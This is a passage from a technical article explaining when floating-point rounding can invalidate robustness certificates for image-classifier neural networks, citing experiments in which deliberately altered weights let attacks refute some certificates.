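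Provably robust floating-point networks therefore exist. Like the theorem for real numbers, this result doesn't provide a practical way to train one or help verify a network that is already trained.

### How much rounding matters in ordinary use

For ordinary networks in single precision, rounding error is usually harmless. Murray searched for false certificates from Tobler and colleagues' exact certifier on their three image classifiers, and found some only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. Changing one pixel by one step on the 0-to-255 scale moves an image by about 0.004. At the distances people actually certify, such as 0.3 for digits, an attack restricted to 8-bit images found no false certificates. Most certified images had margins far larger than the rounding error.

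That safety depends on the weights. Murray altered the digit classifier so that its rounding errors became about a million times larger, while its accuracy stayed at 98.33 percent. The exact certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, and the attack refuted 24 of those certificates at a distance of 0.3. For an altered CIFAR-10 network, the attack refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9 percent. The certifier with error terms certified none of the altered networks' images at these distances, so it rejected every certificate that the attack had refuted.

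A user who trained the network, runs it in single precision and has proved a property by a wide margin can therefore worry less about rounding than about export mistakes. Rounding is a greater risk if the weights come from an unknown source, if engineers convert the network to half precision after the proof, or if the bound barely clears its threshold. An error of one millionth could invalidate a result with a margin of 0.0000005, but not one with a margin of 0.5.
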